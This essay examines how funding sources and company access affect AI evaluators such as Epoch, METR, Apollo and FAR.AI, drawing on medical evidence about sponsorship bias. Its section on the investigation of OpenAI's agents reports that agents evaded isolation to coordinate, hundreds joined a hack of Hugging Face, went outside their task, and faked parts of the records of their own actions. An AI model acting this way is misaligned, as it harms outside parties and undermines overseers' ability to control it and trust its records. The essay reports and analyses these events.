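Medicine has much better evidence than most fields on whether paying for research changes the results. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in a Cochrane Collaboration review, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other drug and device studies. Favourable results were 27% more common in the manufacturer-sponsored studies, and favourable conclusions were 34% more common. Both groups did about equally well on the usual checks for sloppy methods, so the difference probably came from something those checks don't cover.

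The choice of comparison may help explain why sponsored studies favour their sponsors. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials comparing antipsychotic drugs with each other and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Rival sponsors got opposite results for the same pair of drugs. A sponsor can get a favourable result without faking anything, for instance by giving the competitor's drug at a dose too low to work well.

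Withholding results can do as much damage. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared journal articles on antidepressants with the trial records that companies had to give the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive.

Evaluations of AI models are the closest parallel in AI safety, because the developer has a product to sell and usually controls access to it. But the medical percentages don't apply to AI evaluations. Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials only because a regulator held the full records, and AI evaluators generally have no such regulator. Philanthropists may also be biased toward overstating risk rather than understating it. A foundation that exists to reduce AI risk has no product to protect,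 but a group it funds would weaken the case for its own funding if it concluded that the risk was small.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished math problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for 300 problems. (The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot.) OpenAI owns the problems, and Epoch can't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

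Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it unveiled its o3 model on 20 December. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI reported that o3 had scored a little over 25% on the benchmark, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

In January 2025 a contractor complained about the arrangement in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements and been told not to email about the problems, and many seem to have assumed that no AI company would see the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments, saying that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who was paying and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later clarified that the contract had allowed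 it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it didn't say which one. That makes the contract a weaker excuse, since Epoch told only some contributors even this much.

The critics mainly worried that OpenAI could run many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score, a concern that didn't depend on OpenAI having cheated. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, but that doesn't obviously rule out using it to steer research. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, and would not have worked on a tool for making AI more capable.

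One defender thought informing the world about AI progress was worth speeding it up somewhat. Another commenter didn't mind OpenAI's funding or access but objected to the concealment. That objection seems right. A benchmark that one company has seen is still useful if readers know about the access, because they can treat that company's score with more caution. For the month after o3's launch, readers who knew about the funding still didn't know about the access.

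Epoch also could not confirm the 25% score at the time. Its lead mathematician believed the score was legitimate, but said Epoch was still developing the set of unseen problems it would use to check it. Besiroglu's apology had suggested that this set already existed.

Epoch AI responded to the dispute over FrontierMath by withholding from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. It also promised to disclose industry funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they start work. It has continued to work for OpenAI and lists two further projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it can publish, but some of its work, such as sensitive government projects, may not be published. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath two months after the dispute, so philanthropists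 are willing to cover at least part of the cost of such work.

### Refusing companies' money or charging them

METR has gone further than Epoch and takes no payment from AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, admitted in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", partly because companies gave it free access to models even for its own research. At the time, METR was still open to some gifts from the companies' employees. It has since ruled out those gifts but kept the free access. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

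METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about METR's terms with the companies it studied. The report assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission, and the companies let METR study their most capable internal models for it. They had no right to approve the published text, an improvement on some of METR's earlier deals. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

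METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had affected which redactions it contested. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might want them.

Each company could also have left the project without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and left, readers would have seen only the four that stayed. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." A company can't cut METR's budget, but it can refuse to give METR access next time.

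Apollo Research thinks companies should pay for evaluations. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price, as evaluators in established industries do, and the fee can't depend on the result. Apollo takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and anyone with a financial interest in a company stays off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but a client can still hire a more lenient evaluator the next year, a familiar problem in auditing.

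FAR.AI's approach falls between METR's and Apollo's. It caps its income from AI developers. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it also keeps the right to publish insights from paid work that don't reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted that right. It will hold back a result so that a company can fix a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. But its confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models, which may be the tests the public would most like to hear about.

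A funder can also refuse some money on behalf of the groups it supports. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. It also tells Manifund's readers that no single donor dominates its pool. A group with an Astralis grant gets money several steps removed from any company, but Astralis can grant only what it raises under these rules.

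The UK's Alignment Project mixes government, philanthropic and company money. OpenAI, which supplies about a fifth of the money, says its grant doesn't influence the selection process. Pooling makes it hard for a company to punish a particular researcher, who may not know whose money paid for the work. The companies could still stop contributing if they disliked the overall results. Although they are rivals, they probably all prefer research on making AI safe to sell over research on whether to stop building it.

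### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened, and the two groups published 91 pages in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

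For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and took no fee. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and free use of its models. They used roughly $400,000 worth of the models, about a seventh of Redwood's entire spending in 2024.

Stan treats Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood as the funding for this investigation, which is only partly right. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which doesn't name Coefficient among its funders and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, but Wijk and colleagues disclose that he was under contract to METR for the work. The press described Redwood and METR as two independent groups, but on this investigation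 they were closer to one team.

Donors' money presumably paid the investigators' salaries and let them drop other work at short notice. Without it, OpenAI could have hired a commercial evaluator or relied on its own inquiry, so philanthropy probably made possible scrutiny that OpenAI didn't pay for. But donations couldn't secure access. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and excluded its own response to the incident and the agents' later compromise of its infrastructure.

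OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the basic terms of its arrangement with the investigators. The investigators' private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. After OpenAI commented on the report, they edited its emphasis and tone, among other things.

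Wijk and colleagues were also aware that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice, the second time with a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They also published findings that were unflattering to the company, including that hundreds of agents had knowingly gone outside their task and that some had successfully faked parts of the records of their own actions.

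The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies under independent supervision, with Jaan Tallinn contributing at least $5 million. Donors can't force companies to accept inspections, but the prize may persuade one that is already half willing. The sum is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and one with something to hide would probably agree only if the law required it.

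### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

METR and Astralis refuse gifts from AI company employees, but wealth from AI can reach METR in other ways. SFF recommends grants to METR, and Tallinn, who funds many of them, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's notice to donors mentions employees of frontier companies but not former employees, so it may not exclude someone who left with a lot of shares.

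Anthropic's listing has made concerns about independence more pressing, because its founders and employees will soon have a lot of money to donate. Critics expect these donors to favour technical research that doesn't threaten AI companies, and to neglect campaigns to slow or stop them. The money could affect groups even before anyone donates it, because a director who hopes for a gift from Anthropic's staff has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

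Defenders can reply that these donors understand the technology unusually well, and that many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. They may also know which research a company would use. Someone who has irrevocably given away shares also has less to lose if the price falls, though employees who give away some shares usually keep others.

Tallinn shows that a donor's investments need not dictate the donor's politics. He holds Anthropic stock, but the priorities SFF lists for him include speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto, none of which seems designed to maximise the stock's value.

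A group that receives shares can reduce its own conflict of interest by selling them quickly. Epoch, by contrast, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that these investments pay off in the futures where its work matters most. That's a reasonable hedge, but it gives a publisher of influential AI forecasts a small financial interest in investors being optimistic about AI. Epoch doesn't say how large the holding is.

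Coefficient Giving donates its equity in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it does not profit from the policy work it funds. The rule dates from 22 October 2026 and also covers biosecurity companies and Good Ventures' investments. Manifund, citing the foundation, reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. The future value of the shares is uncertain.

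The rule leaves two gaps. Coefficient has given the malaria charity money before, so if the shares do well, Coefficient may be able to give the charity less of its own money and spend the difference elsewhere. The rule as announced also concerns the investments Coefficient and Good Ventures make, so it isn't clear whether the rule affects the Anthropic stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved into another nonprofit in 2025.

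The OpenAI Foundation has the clearest conflict of interest. Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs its AI resilience team. If a group it funded found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models, the finding would reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation might still welcome such a finding, but it has no application route for AI safety work and no public list of its resilience grants, so outsiders can't check whether any of OpenAI's critics have received one.

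### Whether a few donors set the agenda

Complaints that rich donors shape AI policy predate all of this money. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also thought it favoured licensing rules that would suit leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which made the criticism harder to dismiss.

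People inside the field have a related worry that when one funder supplies over half the money, a topic it drops can nearly disappear. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, listed kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups associated with the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Each of these decisions may have been defensible.

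Tuna defended this kind of discretion in an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, arguing that governments have to justify decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropists are freer to take risks under uncertainty. That is a fair description of why anyone funded AI safety research in 2015. Critics object to more or less the same freedom when the subject is national policy, because the public can't vote a philanthropist out.

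Congressional offices don't have to take a fellow's advice, and foundations that care more about discrimination or jobs can fund their own experts. Coefficient itself has asked for more funders who make their own decisions. Some of the excluded groups have also regained funding. MIRI, for example, received $10 million from Moskovitz personally, though this does little to spread power among more funders.

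These complaints are about which work gets money, and none describes a funder changing a finding. There is some evidence that funded groups will publish results that don't suit their side. In July 2025, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, which was awkward for anyone raising money by pointing to rapid AI progress. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI partly to preserve an unusual point of view.

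A shared outlook is harder to rule out, because the same people move between funders, research groups and AI companies. Dario Amodei, who helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's papers in 2016, now runs Anthropic. Cotra made AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy before joining METR and investigating OpenAI's agents. This is partly unavoidable in a small field, and a former grantmaker may be an excellent investigator. But people who have read the same arguments and worked in the same offices can miss the same things, and conflict-of-interest forms don't cover that. Funding a few competent sceptics to challenge the field's main assumptions would probably do more good than another rule about donations.

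A group that relies on one funder has more to lose by publishing a result that funder dislikes. Suppose doing so cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 70%. A group that gets 98% of its gifts from that funder, as Epoch did from Coefficient in 2026, would lose about 20% of its expected donations. A group with twelve equal funders would lose less than 2%. Longer grants postpone this risk but don't remove it. Epoch would risk much less by annoying Coefficient in 2027 than in 2029, when its three-year renewal is running out.
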